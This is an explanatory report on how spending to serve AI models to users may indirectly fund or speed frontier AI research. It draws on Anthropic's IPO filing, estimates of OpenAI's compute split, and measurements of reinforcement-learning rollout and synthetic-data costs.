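# How spending on AI deployment contributes indirectly to frontier AI capability

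## What deployment spending is and how it could advance the frontier

Deployment spending is the money that companies spend on running finished AI models for outside users, including the chips and data centres needed to run them. It covers the electricity and hardware used when a chatbot answers a student's question about an essay, or when a coding assistant fixes a bug for a bank's programmers. Running a model does not change it, and improving models is a separate expense. A handful of laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, work on improving frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time.

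The most detailed public accounts of such a laboratory are in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. People in the industry disagree about whether the money spent on serving customers also advances the frontier, partly because they classify the spending differently.

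### How a model is made and then served

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the model does something useful. In the first stage, pre-training, the program adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in enormous amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* defines tokens as the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. In the next stage, post-training, the model learns from examples of good answers. It also attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

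Pre-training and post-training together make up the final training run, which produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the work that comes before it: experiments at various scales, generating training data with other models, testing which ideas work, and training models that are never released. Research compute covers all of this, the final run, and the use a laboratory's own researchers make of its models. Final runs are the smaller part of it. Denain and Wu estimate that they accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024.

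Compute itself is the computing work that AI chips do. People count it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), in chip-hours or in dollars, and Denain and Wu convert between the three with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. At 25% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 operations on H100s needs about 11.2 million chip-hours, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Halving the utilisation doubles the cost. Utilisation affects any comparison of budgets because experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting, and so tend to get fewer operations per dollar than a final run does.

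Inference means running an existing model to produce output. A laboratory pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all later use, as Redwood Research notes in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, but it pays for inference every time the model is used. Serving is inference for outside users, whether or not they pay. Researchers also run inference to test models, write training data, and generate the scored attempts used in post-training, called rollouts, so an "inference" budget can include a good deal of research. Many discussions of AI budgets nonetheless treat "inference" and "serving" as interchangeable.

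Company accounts use different categories again. Anthropic reports a cost of revenue, which is the cost of running Claude for paying customers; research and development, which includes the company's internal use of Claude; and sales and marketing. The cost of revenue excludes free users. A chip can also move between categories. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it decides the split. The same chip might serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment at night. "Deployment spending" describes a chip's current use, but the company may have ordered the chip more than a year earlier for both uses.

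Plenty of deployment also happens outside the frontier laboratories. The research institute Epoch AI tentatively estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five laboratories with the most computing capacity probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It suggests that the rest goes to smaller developers, models that anyone may download and run, and systems for other purposes, such as choosing posts and advertisements on social networks.

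### Two readings of the same spending

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), thinks the large laboratories' funding totals make their research look bigger than it is. In November 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how SSI would find out which of its ideas work when it has far less compute than its rivals. Sutskever replied that SSI had raised $3 billion and that, although others had raised much more, their big sums were "earmarked for inference". He added that a product also needs engineers and salespeople, and that much of a company's research effort goes into product features. Once all that is subtracted, he said, the gap in research "becomes a lot smaller".

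He also doubts that new ideas need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. The transformer is the design behind today's language models, and no experiment in the paper that introduced it used more than 64 chips. He grants that more compute helps a company that wants to build the very best system.

Patel objected that by public estimates OpenAI spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, which is more than SSI's entire funding. Sutskever did not dispute the number but replied that a big laboratory spreads its research compute over many projects and many kinds of data. That is a fair point about how effectively the money is spent, but in making it he concedes that a large gap in research spending remains after other spending is subtracted.

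Sutskever's arithmetic implies that deployment does nothing for the frontier only if serving customers also gives a laboratory little knowledge or money in return. He never claims this. Later in the same interview, he says he expects a future superintelligent system to enter the economy as an eager learner and pick up its jobs by trial and error, which would make deployment part of how the system becomes capable. He clearly believes that headline spending overstates research spending, but his remarks give little support to the stronger view that a laboratory learns little from serving customers.

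Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues that commercial use pays for progress. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes a loop in which compute makes better research possible, research makes better models, better models attract users, and users bring revenue, which "funds the next wave of compute and innovation." As evidence, she reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion.

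These figures mostly support one half of the loop. Friar interprets them as showing that more compute let OpenAI serve more customers, and she adds that even more compute would have brought in customers faster. The other half, in which revenue pays for research, rests on the company's own account, and the figures would look the same if investors had paid for every experiment. Outside observers do expect revenue to fund research. SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip-industry analysts, wrote in 2026 that it expected Anthropic to put the money from its superior margins into new models.

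The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026), while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. If both trends hold and utilisation stays constant, a laboratory that wants to keep up must spend roughly 3.4 times as much on training each year, or take chips from other uses.

Sutskever and Friar contradict each other less than they seem. Sutskever is describing how an existing budget is divided, while Friar is explaining where the next one comes from. A laboratory could spend most of its compute on serving customers, leaving far less for research than its total compute suggests, and still fund all of that research with customer revenue. The disagreement that matters is about what would happen to the research without those customers.

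### Taking the deployment away

The indirect contribution of deployment spending is the frontier progress that would not have happened, or would have come later, without it. One can estimate this by comparing the actual frontier with the frontier in a hypothetical world where laboratories train models but never offer them to outside users, and nobody builds the chips and data centres for doing so. The scientists, the published ideas and the savings available to investors are the same in both worlds. The difference between the two frontiers after a few years is the indirect contribution, which can be expressed as months of delay or as research compute lost.

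Keeping everything else the same still allows people to make different decisions. Investors have the same wealth in the imagined world, but they may use it differently once there are no customers, and the answer can depend on how they use it.

A hypothetical laboratory shows why deployment can add less to a research budget than the amount of sales revenue spent on research. The laboratory earns $7 billion a year from customers, spends $3 billion serving them, and puts the remaining $4 billion into research. Investors add $6 billion, bringing the research budget to $10 billion. If the laboratory had no customers, and investors believed in the research enough to replace $3 billion of the lost money, the budget would be $9 billion. Deployment therefore adds $1 billion, or 25 cents for each dollar of sales revenue spent on research.

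If investors had replaced none of the sales money, the contribution would have been the full $4 billion. Investors might instead have seen the lack of customers as a reason to withdraw money. If they had cut their own $6 billion to $2 billion, research spending would have fallen by $8 billion, twice the accountant's figure. The contribution is M − R, where M is the sales money spent on research and R is the extra money investors would have supplied without it. R is negative if they would have withdrawn money. The company's books record M but not R, so they are the same in all three cases.

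Real cases offer only hints about R. SSI has raised its $3 billion while, as Sutskever told Patel, it just focuses on research, and Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever* put its valuation at $32 billion. So some investors will pay for research without any sales. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president testified his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and SSI's example is little evidence of whether investors would cover a bill that large. SSI's investors may also have backed it partly because they had seen other laboratories find customers, an example they would not have had in a world without deployment.

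Anthropic's balance sheet also complicates the link between revenue and research. By 30 June 2026, the company had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a passage in its filing highlighted by the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. With more than $130 billion unspent, it is hard to argue that an extra dollar of revenue that day would have added a dollar to research spending. Yet the company has also committed to roughly $800 billion of future computing capacity, by Tom's Hardware's calculation, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. Revenue may matter more for how much Anthropic is willing to order than for what it can afford now.

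The result of the test probably also differs between laboratories. Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory belong to companies that made large profits from advertising before chatbots existed, and those companies would still have much of that money without their chatbots.

### The channels, and an effect in the other direction

Deployment spending could advance frontier AI through four channels. The most obvious is revenue, because what customers pay beyond the cost of serving them can buy research compute. Second, sales and heavy use can attract capital from investors and compute suppliers, which are sometimes the same firms. Amazon and Google, for example, both invest in Anthropic and sell it compute, according to Hindustan Times. Third, users' conversations, ratings and records of finished work can become training data. Fourth, if manufacturers can make accelerators, the chips built or adapted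 for AI work, more cheaply in larger volumes, research gets cheaper too. This last channel could be broad because deployment by companies with no connection to a frontier laboratory can also contribute to it.

Deployment also competes with research for chips. Chips serving customers are unavailable for experiments, and Anthropic states in its filing that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. Buyers also bid against one another. Epoch AI estimated that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% over the first months of 2026, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply. Without deployment, there might be less money for research, but researchers could immediately use the chips that would otherwise serve customers. The indirect contribution is therefore the gain from extra research money minus the loss of those chips, and it could be negative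 for a while. The balance may depend on the period considered, because new capacity is slow to arrive. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build.

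## How laboratories divide compute between research and serving customers

An indirect channel matters less the more a laboratory already spends on research. Suppose data from users saved a laboratory $500 million a year on experiments. That would equal about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but about 4% of what Anthropic would spend in 2026 if it kept up its pace from the first half of the year. Most of what outsiders know about the split between research and serving comes from leaked documents and estimates, and even Anthropic's prospectus gives only part of it directly.

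### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

The Information and The New York Times reported on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. According to these reports, which Epoch AI compiled, OpenAI's compute spending for the year was $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was only the part of the research bill assigned to 2024, because OpenAI had spread the bill over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion. It therefore estimated about $5 billion for research and training combined, compared with about $2 billion for inference.

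On these figures, research took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending. The number of years is a guess, but assuming three would raise research compute to $6 billion and its share only to 77%. A bigger weakness is that the figures for the last quarter of 2024 were still forecasts when OpenAI wrote the documents. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue of around $3.7 billion and its widely reported heavy losses were consistent with a compute bill of roughly $6 billion. This is a reasonable check on the total, but only weak evidence of how OpenAI divided it between research and serving customers.

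By 2025 the split between research and serving was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI cites media reports that the company spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, so research and serving would each have cost about $8 billion. Research spending grew by around 60% from 2024, but its share fell because the cost of serving more than quadrupled.

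OpenAI has not published accounts that would settle the matter, and its filing for a share offering was confidential (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). Some of its 2025 figures have leaked, however. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company spent $34 billion in total. Close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That is consistent with the reported $16 billion compute bill, although some of the money may have been for other things.

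Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own products, such as Copilot, and OpenAI's compute figures presumably exclude that work. Epoch AI estimates that including it might raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. If OpenAI divided its own compute evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, adding 25% for Microsoft's serving would reduce research to 40% of the compute devoted to OpenAI's models.

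### How little goes to final training runs

The figure of about a tenth for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 comes from Epoch AI, which estimated the cost of the models OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and the end of March 2025. That window allows for the delay between training a model and releasing it.

OpenAI's most expensive final training run was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI estimated its cost by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly price, because it had better evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, than about the number of operations. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges (63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour) give a cost of about $390 million. That is most of the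 roughly $500 million that Epoch AI assigns to all of OpenAI's final runs, so an error about this one model would noticeably change the share of spending that went to final runs.

For other models, Epoch AI estimated cost from the number of operations used in training. It estimated 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4o, which would cost between $22 million and $112 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. It knew much less about OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. It estimated that their extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

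When two Chinese developers sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed how much they had spent on research compute. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs, which came to 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The share at OpenAI was 9.6%.

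The totals come from company documents, but the cost of the runs has to be estimated by converting FLOP to dollars, which is imprecise. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100-class chips then costs $12 million with the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $56 million with the lowest utilisation and highest price. To measure how much this uncertainty affects the total, they calculate it 50,000 times with randomly drawn values. Each time, they apply the same utilisation and price to all the models, because they think both depend mainly on market conditions at the time. This means that if the true price was higher than they assumed, every run cost more, and the errors do not cancel out.

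The cost of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its scored attempts, is harder to estimate. This stage involves a lot of inference, which uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than pre-training does. Denain and Wu's main text assumes 5% to 20% utilisation for this stage, but their appendix assumes 1% to 10%. The same work costs twice as much at 10% utilisation as at 20%, and five times as much at 1% as at 5%. The inconsistency would matter more for newer models if their developers spend more of the final training run on reinforcement learning.

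MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final training runs, the company's share falls to 12.2%, close to the shares of the other two companies. That figure is too low, because the research budget in the calculation still includes experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's true share may be lower than 12.3%, because its disclosed total covers fees to outside compute suppliers but not research on its own hardware.

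Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs, since they can copy methods that others have tested. They note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. MiniMax's share fits the prediction but Z.ai's does not, so the three companies are weak evidence for or against it. The three are better evidence that most research compute goes to something other than the released model, since this is true of all of them despite large differences in budget, country and business.

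For a frontier laboratory, total research compute is therefore a better basis for comparison than the cost of a final run. An extra $500 million in 2024 would have doubled OpenAI's spending on final runs but increased its spending on research compute by only a tenth. A channel would look ten times as important if compared only with the final run, but the laboratory also has to pay for the experiments it uses to decide what to train.

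### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's figures are firmer because the total comes from the company's own filing. Its computing costs include fees to cloud providers, rent for data centres, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Tom's Hardware divided the total as follows, in billions of dollars:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
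| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use of Claude, at most (estimate) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The top two rows are Anthropic's numbers, and the bottom two are Tom's Hardware's estimates. The last row is the total minus both kinds of serving. It is a minimum because the estimate for free use is a maximum.

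Serving free and paying users took at most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 49% a year earlier. Spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold, while spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold.

OpenAI's split moved towards serving between 2024 and 2025, whereas Anthropic's moved towards research over the following year. Their different customers may explain part of this. OpenAI serves around a billion users, while Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses. Anthropic also had less compute than its customers wanted, and Tom's Hardware suggests that the shortage held serving costs down. Meeting demand in early 2026 may therefore have required more than the third of its compute that Anthropic used for serving.

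Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added results for July to September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* puts compute and infrastructure expenses for those three months at $10 billion, more than in the whole first half. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that compute expenses over nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion and a similar third-quarter figure of about $9.8 billion.

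About half of the quarter's compute spending was for capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice. The amendment, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), attributes the quarter's operating loss partly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic buys such capacity when demand exceeds what it ordered in advance, so customers may well have used much of it. If they used all of it, serving took at least half of the quarter's compute spending, and research no longer had the two-thirds share it had in the first half of the year. But Anthropic pools its chips, so its reason for buying the extra capacity does not establish which jobs ran on it.

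### Problems with comparing the splits

OpenAI's and Anthropic's research figures measure slightly different things. Epoch AI combined OpenAI's "training" and "research" compute because nobody outside the company knows how it distinguishes them. Anthropic's research category includes employees' use of Claude, some of which may have little to do with developing models. The $5.93 billion is therefore a minimum for training, research and internal use together, and the part that advances the frontier could be smaller.

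Both companies' research budgets also pay for product work. OpenAI's final training runs in Epoch AI's estimate include Sora Turbo, a video generator, and GPT-4o mini, a small model that is cheaper to run than GPT-4o. Epoch AI counts training a small model as research, although the main benefit may be cheaper serving. This fits Sutskever's complaint that large laboratories spend much of their research effort on product features. None of the published figures show how much of the research budgets goes to product work. Subtracting all of it would understate spending on frontier capability, since a method that a team develops for a product can also improve the next frontier model.

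Even exact figures for spending on research and on serving customers would not show how computing operations were divided between them, because utilisation varies by type of work and prices vary too. If Anthropic paid 50% more per chip-hour for its short-term capacity, the $5.0 billion bought computing that would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts. Dollar figures help show what revenue can pay for, but estimating how many experiments a laboratory ran requires knowing how many chips it used and how fully it used them.

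### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

To compare different kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, judged by peak speed. Its estimates for the end of 2025 cover all the compute each laboratory used, for research and serving together:

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
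| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI and now part of SpaceX. The range for SpaceXAI is narrow because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. For OpenAI, Epoch AI converted the disclosed 1.9 gigawatts using the specifications of the Nvidia chips it thinks the company had. For Anthropic, the evidence includes an internal memo in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts.

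The estimates for Google and Meta are less certain, because outsiders know more about what the parent companies own than about what their laboratories use. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total, but says that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves Gemini models to companies and rents chips to outside customers. The other half covers Google DeepMind's research and other systems, such as those that recommend videos. The estimated ranges for Google DeepMind and OpenAI overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have had more compute.

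Estimating the laboratories' share of the world's compute also requires estimating how many chips were running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million, based on median estimates, which is 22% of the larger total and 30% of the smaller one. This matches Epoch AI's range of 20% to 30%.

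On the same estimates, the five laboratories together had about 6.1 million. That is 38% of operating compute if data centres took one quarter to install their chips, but 51% if they took two. Epoch AI's judgement that the five probably had less than half is therefore reasonable, but it depends on the installation time.

OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the world's compute is likely to rise. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at OpenAI's pace while the world total keeps tripling each year. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. With little share left to gain, the growth of their compute for both research and serving customers would then depend on how fast the industry could produce more chips.

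## Inference that trains models: reinforcement-learning rollouts and synthetic data

Generating answers for customers and generating rollouts for a training run are nearly the same work, often done with the same software, but only the first is deployment. For a model that learns mostly by reinforcement learning, generating rollouts can cost more than pre-training.

### One step of reinforcement learning

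*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage of the short loop that reinforcement learning repeats. A control program picks a batch of tasks, such as maths problems or software bugs. The current model attempts each task several times, producing a group of rollouts. A program or another model scores every rollout, for instance by running the tests that come with a coding task. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and sends the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts, which start on the next batch.

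*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports how many rollouts were used in each round of training a maths and coding model of the same name. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, making 4,096 rollouts. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, with an adjustment for length. The training program then updated the model eight times, using 512 rollouts each time.

The effect of a rollout depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. INTELLECT-2 used a method called GRPO, which calculates an "advantage" for each rollout:

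advantage = (score − group's mean score) ÷ group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal about the task, although it costs just as much to generate.

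Rollouts also take very different amounts of time. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of Beam, a model that anyone may download. Beam's median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour, and about one update in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. Reflection therefore generated rollouts and trained on them at the same time, on separate chips. As a result, the model had usually changed several times by the time a rollout reached the training program. A moderate delay seems to do little harm. When INTELLECT-2's developers tested such delays on a small model, rollouts up to four updates old worked as well as fresh ones.

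### Operations and chip time

For a model with N parameters, generating one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on that token takes about 6N more. Running the model forward again takes 2N, and working backwards through it to calculate how to change each parameter takes about 4N. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses these figures to arrive at a total of 8N operations per token of a rollout, a quarter of which are for generation.

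Long texts need additional operations to relate each token to the earlier ones. Under the formula in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), these operations are also three times as numerous in training as in generation, so generation still accounts for a quarter of the total. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only that part. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for each token. Generating a 10,000-token rollout with Beam would take about 4.7 × 10^14 operations, and training on it would take about 1.4 × 10^15, excluding the additional operations for long texts.

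Generation takes a larger share of chip time than of operations because the chip's arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for memory. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory for each token. *History Rhymes* (2025) identifies the speed of that memory as the limit on generation. Training can process all the tokens of a finished rollout together, so it does far more arithmetic for each fetch.

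The share of chip time that goes to rollouts is:

rollout share = (2 ÷ generation utilisation) ÷ (2 ÷ generation utilisation + 6 ÷ training utilisation)

Suppose generating rollouts achieves 5% utilisation and training achieves 35%. Generation then needs 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time, while training needs 6 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 17. Rollouts therefore take 70% of the chip time but account for a quarter of the operations.

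Both utilisations are assumptions. The 35% is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, and is probably generous for reinforcement learning. Beam's pre-training ran at 21%, and a later stage of training on very long texts managed only 7.7%. For generation, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes 10% for OpenAI's serving in 2024. The result changes a good deal within these ranges:

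| Generation utilisation | Training utilisation | Rollout share if training uses every rollout | Rollout share if training uses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 70% | 82% |
| 10% | 35% | 54% | 70% |
| 5% | 21% | 58% | 74% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 34% | 51% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 72% | 84% |

The last column matters because laboratories discard many rollouts. If the training program uses only half of them, generation takes 4N operations for each token used in training, and its share of all operations rises from 25% to 40%. INTELLECT-2's developers discarded every group with zero advantages and kept generating until they had a full batch of useful ones. Reflection discarded rollouts that missed a deadline. Gholipour and colleagues list a method called GRESO, which skips problems that it predicts will produce useless groups. It reached the same model quality with 3.35 times fewer rollouts, which suggests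 that about 70% of the rollouts in the ordinary version had contributed little.

Published figures rarely show the utilisation achieved during generation. *Planner-R1* (2025) notes that the training software VERL reports utilisation for parameter updates only, and the figure in *ThunderSync* (2026) also leaves out the operations and chips used for generation.

Beam's chip numbers allow a rough estimate of utilisation. Reflection used up to 8,576 chips to generate rollouts and 1,920 to train on them, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. If the training chips ran at 13.7% utilisation, as they did in an earlier stage with moderately long texts, the generating chips achieved about 1%, counting just the operations that produced tokens used in training. Utilisation for the whole process would be about 3%, which is within the lower of Denain and Wu's two ranges for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. The estimate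 excludes the generating chips' other work, such as reprocessing long conversation histories after the parameters changed. Reflection found that for much of the run these chips had to process more new input than they generated as output.

### How much of training goes to rollouts

Measurements from training runs broadly agree with this arithmetic and show that answer length matters most. In *History Rhymes*, generation took 91% of reinforcement-learning time for a maths model and 84% for a coding model when rollouts could run to 16,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 or more, it took over 95%. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured 58% to 71% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% when the model wrote fairly short answers and 58% when it reasoned at length.

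*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) shows the effect within a single project. Generation took up 23% of the larger model's time in a short first stage of reinforcement learning and 87% in the next stage, where the model wrote long chains of reasoning.

These percentages are shares of time, including time when chips are idle. *History Rhymes* reports that the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation phase while it waited for the longest rollout to end. A laboratory pays for idle chips too, so the percentages are a fair guide to cost but overstate how much computing the rollouts need.

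When generation and training run on separate chips, the split is often more even. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which covers a model that operates computers through their screens, describes 512 chips divided equally between the two jobs. *T1* (2026) also reports about half. *Maco-RL* (2026) used 64 chips for training and only 32 to 40 for generation. Developers choose the split to suit the task, since the faster side has to wait for the slower one. T1's team cut the time for one step from about 60 minutes to 23 by moving from one group of generating chips to three, without adding hardware. A rollout share of 70% is a reasonable middle value, but it does not fit every run.

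The chips generating rollouts made up about 80% to 84% of Beam's total over the run. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, compared with 6,144 chips for 21.9 days of pre-training. If all the chips ran throughout, reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million chip-hours and pre-training took 3.2 million. Rollouts alone took up to 5.8 million, or 1.8 times as many as pre-training. The Qwen-CUA run needed about 61,000 chip-hours, less than a hundredth of Beam's. For the two CantoneseLLM models together, the main stage of reinforcement learning took 1,697 chip-hours and all other training took 327, excluding pre-training, because the developers started from pre-trained models.

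Beam scored 43% on a software-engineering test on which one of DeepSeek's models scored 74%, so it is not a frontier model, and the proportions at a frontier laboratory may well be different. Beam is still good evidence that a company can run reinforcement learning on this scale without customers. The tasks for its main reinforcement-learning run came from public code repositories, paid suppliers and Reflection's own software, and the 100 million rollouts in its post-training did not depend on real users' sessions.

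### Synthetic data

Laboratories also use models to write training material in advance. A model produces questions, answers or whole tasks, other programs and models check them, and the laboratory trains on those that pass. Unlike rollouts, synthetic data can come from a model other than the one being trained, and one batch can be reused in several training runs.

Reflection's team made some of Beam's training data from questions that people had posted about technical problems. A model rewrote each question to remove personal details, then answered it without seeing the answer that the original poster had accepted. The team scored both the rewritten questions and the new answers, and removed the weak ones. They could keep an answer that reached a valid conclusion in a different way from the accepted answer.

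For practice in using a computer's command line, the team generated tasks, each with a workspace, a hidden test and a reference solution. It ran every task to confirm that the test failed before any work was done and passed with the reference solution. These checks matter because a faulty test rewards bad behaviour. For the main reinforcement-learning run, Reflection started with several million synthetic and non-synthetic tasks and kept just under a million.

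Filtering increases the compute needed to produce synthetic data. Dean guesses that OpenAI generated about 16 tokens with GPT-4o for each token good enough to keep. At 2N operations per generated token, each kept token would take 32N operations to produce, compared with 6N to train on if the model being trained were the same size. Generation would then account for 84% of the operations for generation and training combined.

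No laboratory's accounts show what synthetic data costs. Denain and Wu include it in the roughly 90% of OpenAI's research compute that did not go to final training runs, but do not estimate it separately. In April 2025, Dean estimated that it took 20% of OpenAI's total compute in 2024, or about 31% of the compute left after subtracting serving and the monitoring of model outputs. He expected it to stay at 20% of a leading laboratory's total in 2025 and 2026, but described that part of the forecast as "a best guess not an informed forecast".

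Dean's breakdown as a whole matches Epoch AI's estimates poorly. He expected serving to fall from 33% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 to 30% in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about a quarter to about half. He also allotted 40% of all compute to training runs in 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply only about 7% for the final runs of released models. Some of that gap arises because Dean includes attempts at larger models that might never be released. He was closer on the growth of post-training, which he expected to reach 60% of training compute in 2026. For Beam, reinforcement learning took up to about 69% of the chip-hours spent on it and pre-training together. But that figure doesn't measure synthetic data made in advance, and nobody outside the laboratories can test his guess of 20%.

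### What cheaper serving gives to training

Customers contribute something to this research because their demand gives companies a reason to make inference cheaper. According to Gholipour and colleagues, developers often generate rollouts with the same programs companies use to serve models, such as vLLM and SGLang. Reflection used SGLang to generate Beam's rollouts and to measure how fast the finished model could serve users. The Qwen-CUA team also used SGLang for rollouts.

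Speculative decoding, for example, helps both. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the part it accepts, so the chip fetches the large model's parameters fewer times. Reflection trained a drafting model with 1.93 billion parameters to serve Beam faster. Gholipour and colleagues report that TLT, a system that uses speculative decoding for rollouts, made reinforcement learning 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast overall without changing the quality of the rollouts. That cuts the chip time for the same training by 41% to 52%. Generation had taken about 85% of the time in TLT's setting, so generation itself must have become roughly 1.9 to 2.6 times as fast.

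The percentage saved on reinforcement learning is the share of chip time spent on rollouts multiplied by the percentage fall in the cost of generation. If rollouts take 70% of the chip time and generation becomes 30% cheaper, reinforcement learning becomes 21% cheaper.

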